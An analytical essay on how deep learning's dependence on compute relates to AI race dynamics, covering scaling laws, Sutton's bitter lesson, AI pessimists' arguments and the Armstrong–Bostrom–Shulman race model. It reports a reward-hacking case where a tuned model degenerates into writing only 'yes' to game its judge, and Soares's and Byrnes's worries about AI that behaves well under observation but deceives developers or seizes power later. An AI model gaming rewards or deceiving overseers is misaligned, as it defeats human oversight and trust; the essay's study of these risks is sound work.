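# Deep learning's dependence on compute and the race between AI developers: the pessimists' case examined

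## Deep learning, compute and what counts as a race

Some of the pessimists who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, of whom Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known, argue that deep learning made the outlook worse by changing how companies develop AI. They say that because developers can make progress by buying more computing power, deep learning rewards capital and speed over theory, concentrates the work in a few competing companies, and leaves safety researchers reacting to systems that already exist. Others blame the institutions under which companies build AI (ownership, funding, laws, norms and agreements) and argue that deep learning would do less damage under different ones.

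Deep learning means building AI by using data to adjust the numbers in a large neural network, without writing its behaviour by hand. Compute means the computing work of training and running such systems, along with the chips, data centres and electricity used for it.

### Training without understanding

A neural network turns text or an image into a prediction through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input is converted to numbers, which pass through layers of small units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next, and a large model has billions of weights. A language model's prediction is a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

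The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by repeating one cycle an enormous number of times. The software feeds the network a passage of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the weights further for particular uses.

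That cycle works without anyone knowing what a given weight does. The rule for adjusting the weights uses only the error and its slope, both of which are calculated. People choose the data, the network's general layout and size, and the error to reduce. The patterns inside the network emerge from the adjustments. In an image model, the early layers typically come to detect edges, and later layers combine these into shapes and faces. So a company can get a better model by training a larger network on more data and still have no idea why the model gave a particular answer. Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of current models as poorly understood.

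Developers know a good deal about the training process, even where they know little about the models it produces. That knowledge has turned out to be equivalent to having a lot more compute.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss is its average prediction error: take the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, take minus the logarithm of it, and average over many tokens. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights at OpenAI and found that the loss fell along a simple curve as compute grew:

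$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, assuming that the developer picks the best model size for the compute budget and has plenty of data, and $C_c$ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Researchers call a measured relationship like this a scaling law. Multiplying $C$ by ten multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} = 0.891$, a cut of about 11 percent, whatever the starting value of $C$.

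With the fitted constant, one petaflop/s-day of compute (about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations) gives a loss of about 2.66, and ten give about 2.37. The tenfold increase raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from 7 percent to a little over 9 percent. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by only about 3.4 percent, and halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ (roughly a million) times as much compute.

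These returns are poor but very reliable, and the reliability probably matters more to an investor. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. It also depended little on clever design. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss barely changed. A developer who trusts the curve can estimate what a training run will achieve before paying for it, which is rarely possible with theoretical research.

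It is less clear how far to trust the curve. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it hard to tell when the laws would hold. They also calculated that the compute trend had to fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, because the data in their recipe grew too slowly to support it. DeepMind's Gopher, a 280-billion-weight model, soon came near that point, using $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or about 6,700 petaflop/s-days.

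*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) then revised the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times the data, whereas the new fits had both growing by about 3.2 times. The test model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of Gopher's weights and was trained on more than four times the data with the same compute, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Part of the earlier mistake came from using the same learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of weight updates, for training runs of every length. A better understanding of training therefore improved results without more compute, which counts somewhat against the idea that capital is all that matters.

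Researchers still disagree about the curve's shape and origin. *Kaplan's* exponent may be an average over two regimes. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports an exponent near 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones, where ten times the compute reduces the loss by only about 7 percent. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and describes the law as a "local empirical model". In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), power laws fit about as well when models predict steps in random walks as when they predict text, so special properties of language can't fully explain the laws.

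Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and warned that models' abilities might change abruptly even while loss falls smoothly. A developer can therefore forecast the next model's loss fairly well while knowing much less about which skills, including dangerous ones, it will have.

### Compute after pre-training

Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the training rule makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics chip) to find out how performance grows with this spending. Their curve flattens:

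$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_C$ is the share of problems solved after spending compute $C$, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. If $B$ is 1, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields 91 percent of the gain and a hundred times yields 99 percent, so more compute beyond that adds almost nothing. Some flattening is built into the measure, because a share of problems solved can't exceed one. The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. For one model, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and the results over the next 50,000 were close to the prediction.

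The ceiling depends on technique. Fixing the numerical precision of the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues still call the field more art than science. They argue that researchers have no reliable way to tell in advance which methods will scale, so they have to find out through large experiments, which most academics can't afford. This bears on the pessimists' claim because it suggests that money is so decisive partly because theory is lacking.

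Later results are mixed. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute, and notes that few such studies exist. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested two proposed curves and found that how well they predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject tested. In their experiments, training on mathematics reliably improved mathematics scores, while scores in other subjects rose or fell depending on the model. Using more compute for reinforcement learning therefore seems to improve mainly the skills the developer trains for.

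The other newer use of compute is at answer time. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps or more attempts take more compute. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on a hard high-school mathematics exam, its o1 model solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt each, 83 percent when it took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. These are a company's figures for its own product, but they fit the familiar pattern in which steady gains require multiplying the compute. Answer-time compute also affects training. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), once developers account for the compute and benefit of drawing several answers, they use compute best by training models on more data than the Chinchilla recipe prescribes.

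### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is the standard text for the idea that compute beats insight. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation eventually win by a large margin. In each field he discussed, built-in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge.

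It is easy to read this as an attack on theory, and I think that reading goes too far.

Sutton argues against writing domain knowledge, such as chess strategy or phonetics, into a system, because "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run." He wants better general methods of search and learning, which researchers still have to find. Chinchilla fits this lesson, although it came from studying how training works. An economist writing for Econlib in early 2026 similarly argues that capital and labour remain complements in AI, with human insight now going into shaping large training runs.

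Two remarks in Sutton's essay give the pessimists some support. He observes that working on human knowledge takes time away from exploiting computation. Similarly, a researcher who wants to understand a trained model before training the next one has to delay the next one. Sutton also advises against looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds. His advice is about what to build into AI systems, but it also gives little reason to expect a simple theory of what training produces.

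Sutton's mechanism also differs from the pessimists'. His argument rests on the falling price of computation, which helps everyone who waits. The pessimists worry about companies that outspend each other to get results before the price falls, a strategy the essay does not recommend.

### Capability, safety and alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A very capable system can be badly aligned, which makes it good at achieving things its developers did not want.

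Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm, and includes alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what a network's weights compute. The categories overlap. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell. OpenAI reported that o1-preview, an early version of o1, responded safely to 93 percent of a set of difficult attempts to get round its rules, compared with 71 percent for the older GPT-4o. It credited the same step-by-step reasoning that had improved the model's mathematics. Any count of "safety work" therefore depends on how the person counting classifies cases like these.

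### When competition becomes a race

The word "race" is more useful when it is limited to contests in which finishing first brings a reward that finishing later does not, and in which a developer can finish sooner by taking less care. People use it for almost any contest between AI companies.

Suppose a company has finished a model and its safety team wants three months to test it. If a rival's earlier release would take most of the market, and skipping the tests would bring the launch forward by three months, then testing lowers the company's chance of winning that market. This puts pressure on the company to skip the tests, but most of the pressure disappears if either condition is false. If customers switch easily and the market has room for several sellers, a three-month delay costs roughly three months of sales. If the law bars untested models from sale and regulators enforce it, skipping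 the tests doesn't bring the launch forward, however much the company would gain by releasing first.

So commercial competition alone is not enough to make a race. Restaurants on the same street compete hard, but none of them captures the whole market by opening first. Drug companies do compete to be first, because the winner gets a patent, but skipping the required trials doesn't get a drug to patients sooner, because the company can't sell it without them.

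Dependence on compute doesn't supply the two conditions either. A company that overtakes its rivals by buying more chips may be just as careful as before. By the 2020 formula, a developer with half its rival's compute ends up with a loss only about 3.5 percent higher. That gap seems too small to decide a race, unless small differences in loss determine which model customers pick, or the leader can use its model to speed up its own research. Followers can also copy the leader through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this successfully with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't by itself produce a model better than the best existing one, but it shortens the time a leader has without close rivals.

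Deep learning bears more directly on the second condition. A programmer who writes rules by hand must understand them at least well enough to write them down. A trained network can work without its developer understanding how, so a developer in a hurry can skip the separate work of understanding it and still have a product to sell. Whether this saves time depends on what laws and customers require before release, and Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026. They also write that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. This is a judgement about incentives and doesn't establish how often companies act on them.

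## The argument in the pessimists' own writings

The pessimists' case against deep learning mostly sits inside longer arguments that advanced AI will kill everyone. Taken out of those arguments, it has four links:

1. Resources replace insight. Developers can get a more capable system by buying chips, electricity and data, without a new idea.
2. Understanding goes unrewarded, because developers don't need to know how a system works in order to build and sell it.
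3. Those who can pay are those who race.
4. Safety research stays behind, working on systems that others have already built.

Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, argues that AI researchers have mostly given up trying to understand minds, which leaves little hope of aligning AI smarter than humans. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute. *The Compendium* (Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, 2024) sets out a worldview on extinction risk for readers without technical knowledge. *The Race to AGI*, a short page by the campaign group ControlAI, covers the same subject. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the same intellectual tasks as humans. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

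ControlAI asserts all four links. Soares argues for every link except the one about racing, which he mentions only in passing. *The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy, Andrea Miotti and three others, concentrates on resources, the race and the poor state of safety research. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress the lack of understanding and also condemn the race. The agreement counts for less than it would among independent sources, since Soares co-wrote the book and Miotti runs ControlAI.

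### Resources and insight

Leahy and colleagues describe a brute-force paradigm that is "bottlenecked by resources, not insights". ControlAI goes further and writes that only resources limit progress. Soares is more careful and grants that there is something to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally, but he thinks the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about it.

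An input is a bottleneck if more of it speeds up the work and more of anything else doesn't. ControlAI's "only" is wrong by that standard, because Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same amount of compute. The argument still works with the weaker premise that money is enough to keep progress going, whether or not insight would speed it up. Even that premise is hard to check, since the companies that buy the most compute also employ many of the people who have the ideas.

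The insight the pessimists want developers to have is an understanding of what a trained model computes, which Chinchilla's better training recipe didn't require.

### Understanding that nobody has to have

Yudkowsky and Soares call AI systems "grown, not crafted", a phrase that Lawfare singles out in its discussion of the book. They explain why this matters in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online supplement to the book. Gradient descent is the procedure that nudges a model's weights during training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when people want an AI to do something new, this procedure produces a mostly working answer by chance, and no engineer chose it. They conclude that engineers who don't understand what they have grown have much less power to shape how it behaves. The supplement loosely describes gradient descent as trial and error, although the adjustments are calculated,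 but the conclusion doesn't depend on that description.

According to the summary by AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research has failed in one important sense. Researchers set out to find the principles behind intelligence, much as aeronautical engineers study which shapes make good wings, and never found them. Yudkowsky and Soares still consider intelligence "probably" understandable in principle, so they object to using a method that works without that understanding.

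Developers could be rewarded for understanding their systems even if they don't need that understanding to build them. Soares describes a world where this happens. He imagines that governments have halted capability progress and that everyone agrees to study the systems that already exist. Research teams prove their understanding in ways that are hard to fake, such as writing small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before, and identifying strange failures in advance. Once several such teams have competing theories, officials can listen to the scientific consensus and decide who gets a licence to build something more capable. Under those rules, understanding would be a developer's most valuable asset, and developers could still be using deep learning.

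Soares thinks the lack of theory makes good rules much harder to write. This is probably the most useful part of his essay for deciding where the blame lies, since the missing reward otherwise looks like a fault of institutions. One company tells officials that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its tests show its AI can't deceive people yet, and a third that it has arranged for its AIs to report on each other. Officials without a theory can't tell which of these claims matter. Soares adds that regulators will find it socially hard to keep refusing everyone if they can't say what is missing.

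He offers no cases of regulators failing in this way, so his claim is a prediction about officials. If he is right, deep learning damages the institutions that could make up for its defects.

### Who races, and why

Leahy and colleagues blame the race on rich, ideologically motivated individuals who believe that AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first. They say that large technology companies now support these people and that governments soon will. ControlAI similarly argues that company leaders want AGI because they expect it to bring about their ideal world, and fear that the wrong people will build it, so they cut corners and obstruct regulation. AI Frontiers describes a race to the bottom with enormous incentives and weak restraints. Soares says only that the people who most want to race ahead have money, power and status.

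These accounts include both conditions for a race, a prize for the first to finish and a gain in speed from taking less care. But they explain the race almost entirely by weak rules and beliefs about AI, and those explanations don't depend on neural networks. People who held the same beliefs about AI built from a theory would have the same motive to hurry.

Deep learning does affect who can act on the motive to race. If progress takes enormous capital, the racers have to be people who can raise it, and their investors will want a return. But that doesn't show that those who can pay will race. Many governments, oil companies and pension funds could have afforded a large training run in 2020 and showed no interest in one. The argument also needs the premise that people with access to capital come to believe in a decisive prize, or that this belief attracts capital to the people who hold it.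 This may well be true of the AI industry, but it doesn't follow from a scaling law.

### Why safety research stays behind

The texts give different reasons for the lag. ControlAI thinks alignment would take decades of research and trillions in investment, and says it now has a handful of people and a couple of hundred million. Leahy and colleagues suspect there isn't enough time, and add that companies in the race have co-opted many of the existing safety efforts. Governments could change most of this by spending more or by slowing the companies down, without anyone giving up deep learning.

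Soares predicts that if an interpretability team works out in detail how a model produces its answers, it will find a mess of hacks and coincidences. Untangling the mess would make the model easier to direct, but also faster and more accurate, because a tangled system wastes effort and sometimes works against itself. He also guesses that wasted effort is easier to spot than a misdirected goal. On this argument, the first big gains would be in capability, someone nearby would use them, and alignment researchers would be left trying to catch up with a stronger system.

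This weakens any preference for theory over deep learning. If understanding raises capability before it solves alignment, an AI field that had remained a science would have run into the same problem. Soares seems to accept this. "Make AI a science again" is only his backup slogan, offered on the condition that someone finds a way to keep the new science from causing a catastrophe before it solves alignment. He would rather stop entirely and look for other routes to a good future, such as uploading (copying human minds into computers). On his account, theory is valuable mainly in a world that has already learned to restrain AI development.

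A commenter on the essay disputed the premise, arguing that researchers may only need to know a network's large-scale properties to be confident that it will behave well in new situations. To rewrite it as an efficient machine, they would need to know its algorithms in fine detail. If researchers can get the first kind of knowledge without the second, they could make progress on alignment without revealing many capability insights, and a theory-led field would look better than Soares allows. Neither Soares nor the commenter has measurements. Soares presents the order of gains as a guess, and the commenter is arguing about what ought to be possible.

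Soares also thinks that theories of alignment will probably fail the first time they matter. He compares testing an AI to making a man called Bob mock-dictator of a town before giving him a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he will do with an army. Only a theory of how the AI thinks could connect its behaviour in the laboratory with its behaviour once it can seize power, and new theories often fail in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics made superb predictions for centuries, but it would send a payload astray at close to the speed of light. The worry concerns any theory of alignment, so it applies at least as much to AI built from a theory as to AI grown by training.

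### The aviation objection

Soares opens his essay by saying that AI used to be a science, when it didn't work very well. One commenter thought the reverse, since researchers now have working systems to study, where before they could only speculate. The commenter's example was the Wright brothers, who made progress by building better gliders. They started from the published aerodynamic data, found much of it wrong and collected their own. They solved the problem of control once they had a capable enough glider. By this account, requiring them to master steering before improving the glider would have kept them from doing so.

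Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, replied that Soares wasn't praising the old research. He wrote that AI used to be a failed science and is now, outside a few small areas, a science that people don't even attempt. He compared modern machine learning to ancient cooking and medicine, where people had some rules of thumb that worked but couldn't explain why. The Wright brothers understood flight far better than anyone understands how a language model does what it does.

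The objection works against the nostalgia but is less effective against the argument about incentives. The Wright brothers got too little lift because their aerodynamic data were wrong, so they had to correct the data to fly. As another commenter pointed out, AI developers can make progress without detailed understanding much more easily than the Wrights could.

The first commenter also described a case that supports both sides. While tuning a language model by reinforcement learning, the commenter used a second model to judge each text by answering a yes-or-no question about it. The word "yes" in a text made the judge more likely to answer "yes". The tuned model became slightly more agreeable, then started every sentence with an affirmation, and eventually wrote nothing except "yes". Working out the cause suggested better methods, such as replacing the judge with a measure of how close a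 text's meaning comes to a stated objective, so building the system did produce real understanding. But the usual remedy, according to the same commenter, is to stop training before the collapse. This leaves the cause in place, and a developer in a hurry can still sell the resulting model.

### Whether the pessimism ever rested on deep learning

In 1879 George Eliot published a chapter whose narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves and drive humans "out of the field". An online discussion of it, *AI Doomerism in 1879* (2025), led Matthew Barnett, a critic of confident predictions of catastrophe, to ask what deep learning had to do with the pessimists' view. He argued that if someone could foresee the core worry more than a century ago, it can't depend deeply on the details of modern AI. He was addressing the claim that catastrophe is more likely than not, rather than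 the modest claim that AI might be dangerous.

One participant answered that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but that this doesn't show the Wright brothers' confidence had no technical basis. People can start from a vague worry and revise it up or down as they learn how AI systems work.

Another reply separated two probabilities:

$$P(\text{catastrophe soon}) = P(\text{AGI soon}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{AGI soon})$$

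Suppose, for illustration, that a pessimist has put the last term at 0.9 since before deep learning worked. If the success of deep learning then raises the chance of AGI soon from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance of catastrophe soon rises from 0.09 to 0.54. The pessimist has become much more worried only because deep learning works, without having learned anything else from it.

This reply defends the pessimists' consistency, but it concedes a good deal. To say that deep learning made the outlook worse by changing how companies develop AI, a pessimist has to compare two routes to the same technology. If $D$ means that AGI arrives through deep learning and $T$ means that it arrives through a theory of intelligence, the claim is that

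$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid D) > P(\text{catastrophe} \mid T).$$

Someone who puts both at 95 percent is as pessimistic as anyone but objects to deep learning only because of its speed. Barnett's challenge is strong here, because much of the older case for catastrophe applies to any superintelligence that doesn't care about people, however its developers built it.

The best answer in the thread is that a good outcome requires a detailed theory of how to put human values into a machine, and that deep learning could deliver superhuman power without one. A route that required a theory of minds would at least have taught its builders something relevant. This fits the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky's defenders add that he objected to neural networks for being opaque long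 before they worked well. The answer does not show how much better the other route would have been, and Soares's view that capability gains come first suggests that the difference could be small.

### The small team that early researchers expected

Before deep learning became dominant, the pessimists had a different route to superintelligence in mind. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the scenario that Yudkowsky and others commonly discussed ten or twenty years earlier. A small team, using very little compute, would build a system that improved itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes, who still largely shares this view, calls it "brain in a box in a basement". The team would build superintelligence first because it had the right ideas, and unless someone had made a breakthrough in alignment, everyone would die.

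This world might seem calmer than the present one, because the team has no investors to satisfy and no product to launch. If it alone has the right theory, it can work on alignment for as long as it likes.

The prize for finishing first, however, would be larger than anything in today's market. A system that reached superintelligence while every other system was still unimpressive could crush or absorb all its competitors. Being careful would also take time. Suppose that finishing the system takes 30 person-years of research. A team of ten that puts everyone on it finishes in three years. If five of the ten work on alignment instead, the team needs six years, and a rival team of ten with the same ideas and no alignment staff would finish three years earlier. Both the prize and the delay would exist even if building the system didn't require a data centre.

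The pressure on a small team in a basement would have depended on whether anyone else had the theory. A secret can leak in an afternoon, while a large data centre takes much longer to build, so a lead based on ideas could have vanished faster than one based on chips. It would also have been hard for the team to know whether it had rivals, or for outsiders to know that the team existed. There would have been less of a race if one careful group had kept the theory to itself. With two or more groups, the race might have been worse despite lower commercial pressure, because the winner would have taken everything.

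### A later paradigm that needs little compute

Byrnes thinks something like the basement scenario still lies ahead. He expects that large language models will never reach superintelligence and that researchers will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. His main evidence is the brain, which shows that a general learning algorithm exists, that it is simple enough to fit in a small genome, and that people haven't found it yet. He thinks AGI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but he isn't very confident in that range.

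Byrnes's guesses about the hardware and research needed are extremely low. He thinks that one consumer gaming graphics card could be about enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress with current methods. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the long run of algorithmic improvements in language models, to the extent that it is real, comes from their reliance on data and compute, so brain-like AI wouldn't need to repeat it.

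If Byrnes is right, resources can no longer substitute for insight, and the ability to pay no longer determines who can race. Byrnes thinks this would be terrible, although it should be good news if dependence on compute causes the trouble. Developers would have little need for early revenue, because they wouldn't have to keep buying compute. But once the method became known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and monitoring the giant data centres would help only slightly. To slow down deliberately, one group would need excellent secrecy and a long lead, which it could then use for testing. Byrnes expects this to allow a delay of months at best. He also expects the new systems to be harder to align than language models and more likely to deceive their developers.

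Others also find language models less frightening than what people once expected. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is a personal assessment by someone who has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of properties of language models and progress in aligning them. The writer guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and still doesn't think it is on track to finish in time. So one can accept that safety research is behind and still think that deep learning made its task easier.

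A pessimist can reply that Byrnes's forecast is speculative. He says in the essay that he believes language models will fall short, but he doesn't argue for this and admits he could be wrong. If language models reach human level first, the successor that needs less compute will arrive too late to matter. Even if his forecast is right, today's spending on compute would still contribute to the danger. He expects that by the time anyone knows how to build human-level systems, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them, and he thinks this makes it more plausible that they could survive without people. Companies racing to scale up language models would have supplied those chips.

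### A test for paradigm against institutions

If the paradigm is to blame, the harm should appear under many different institutions and fade when developers use another technique. If institutions are to blame, switching techniques should leave the harm in place, while different rules should reduce it. The paradigm and the institutions may also make each other worse.

One kind of harm is developers skipping safety tests to finish sooner. The invented figures below show what percentage of developers would do this in each of four worlds, under each of the three explanations.

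| Explanation | Deep learning, weak rules | Deep learning, strict rules | Theory-led AI, weak rules | Theory-led AI, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault of the paradigm | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Fault of institutions | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Each amplifies the other | 60 | 25 | 25 | 20 |

The present world resembles the first column, where all three explanations give the same figure. Finding that AI companies skip tests today therefore does nothing to settle which explanation is right. The other columns separate them. To measure amplification, take the difference that the technique makes under weak rules and subtract the difference that it makes under strict rules:

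$$(S_{D,\text{weak}} - S_{T,\text{weak}}) - (S_{D,\text{strict}} - S_{T,\text{strict}})$$

Here $S$ is the percentage of developers who skip tests, $D$ stands for deep learning and $T$ for theory-led AI. The third row gives $(60 - 25) - (25 - 20) = 30$, and the other two rows give zero. In a world like the one in the third row, changing either the technique or the rules removes most of the harm, so it would be a mistake to treat the two kinds of blame as shares of a fixed total.

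There are no figures for theory-led AI, because nobody has built a leading AI system that way. Evidence about it has to come from substitutes such as mathematical models, experiments with games, and other technologies whose developers competed without deep learning. Each substitute differs from current AI development in more than technique. Nuclear engineers, for instance, had a better theory than AI developers have, but they also worked under governments at war.

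Soares's point about regulators also complicates the second column. If officials can't judge the safety of systems that nobody understands, strict rules for deep learning may fail in practice, leaving the measured figure near 60. That would look like a fault of deep learning itself. But rules that officials could enforce without understanding the systems, such as a limit on the size of training runs, might still lower the figure. A fair comparison therefore has to separate rules that depend on judging a model's internal workings from rules that don't.

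## A mathematical model that links the technology to the danger of a race

In a mathematical model, we can vary the technology while holding the institutions fixed, which no historical comparison can do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the model that much later work on AI races builds on. One of its quantities, μ, mostly describes the technology. The others describe how many teams compete, how much they mind losing and what they know about each other, all of which laws and agreements can change.

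### The rules of the game

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, the talent, money and other resources that let it work quickly. c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

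A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops all its precautions gains one point of score, while the most capable team can be at most μ points ahead of the least capable. So μ is the ratio of the largest possible lead in capability to the gain from dropping all precautions. Suppose that abandoning all safety work would save a company six months. If the strongest possible company is a year ahead of the weakest, μ is 2, and the weakest can't win by being reckless. If the lead is only three months, μ is 0.5, and a weak, reckless company can beat a strong, careful one.

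### Teams that don't know how good they are

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, every team faces the same decision. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

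To find it, suppose that every team has chosen the same s and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. The team now also wins when its capability falls short of the best rival's by less than ε. Since its capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length μ, this adds about ε/μ to its chance of winning, however many rivals it has.
2. Winning is worth s on average, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e). Each extra win is therefore worth the difference, which is se, and the expected gain is εse/μ.
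3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected cost is ε/n.

If the gain is larger than the cost, every team wants to cut its safety, and if the cost is larger, every team wants to raise it. They stop when the two are equal:

$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

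The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). When μ is at least en, all the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. Each team has a 50 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50 percent chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one team cuts its safety to 0.4, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent but its payoff falls to 0.238. Raising its safety to 0.6 also lowers its payoff, to 0.243. Both teams would get 0.5 if they both chose complete safety, but they can't sustain this without an agreement, because either team could raise its own payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9.

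If μ is 2, the same two teams choose complete safety, with the same enmity and no agreement. Only the technology has changed.

### What knowledge does to the risk

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win and can afford to be careful, while a weak one has little to lose by cutting corners. In equilibrium a team chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and its average capability is nμ/(n + 1), which gives a risk of

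$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)} \quad \text{for } \mu < en-e+1.$$

For larger values of μ, the risk is $(en-e+1)^n / \big((n+1)\mu^n\big)$.

If every capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety $s_{\text{top}}$, the second team has to go below $s_{\text{top}} - \Delta$, so that is the most it can expect from winning. Staying behind gives it $(1-e)s_{\text{top}}$. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once $s_{\text{top}}$ is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is

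$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} \quad \text{for } \mu < e,$$

and for larger values of μ one adds $(\mu-e)^{n+1} / \big(e(n+1)\mu^n\big)$.

These formulas give the following risks of disaster, in percent, when e = 1.

| Teams | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 5 | 2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

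In every row of the table, the danger is lowest when the teams don't know how they compare with each other. A team without that knowledge can't tell when cutting its precautions would be to its advantage, but two teams that know they are close will both cut them.

Going from two teams to five raises the risk everywhere in the table. With public information, the risk rises because the average lead falls from μ/3 to μ/6. But when information is private and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk. At μ = 10, it falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

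### Enmity and the two kinds of blame

For a given number of teams, the risk depends only on the ratio μ/e when there is no information or public information. Halving the enmity therefore reduces the risk as much as doubling μ. For two teams with μ = 1, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50 percent to zero without information, and from 67 percent to 42 percent with public information. With private information, the risk falls only to 56 percent, so publishing everyone's capabilities would make the race safer at e = 0.5.

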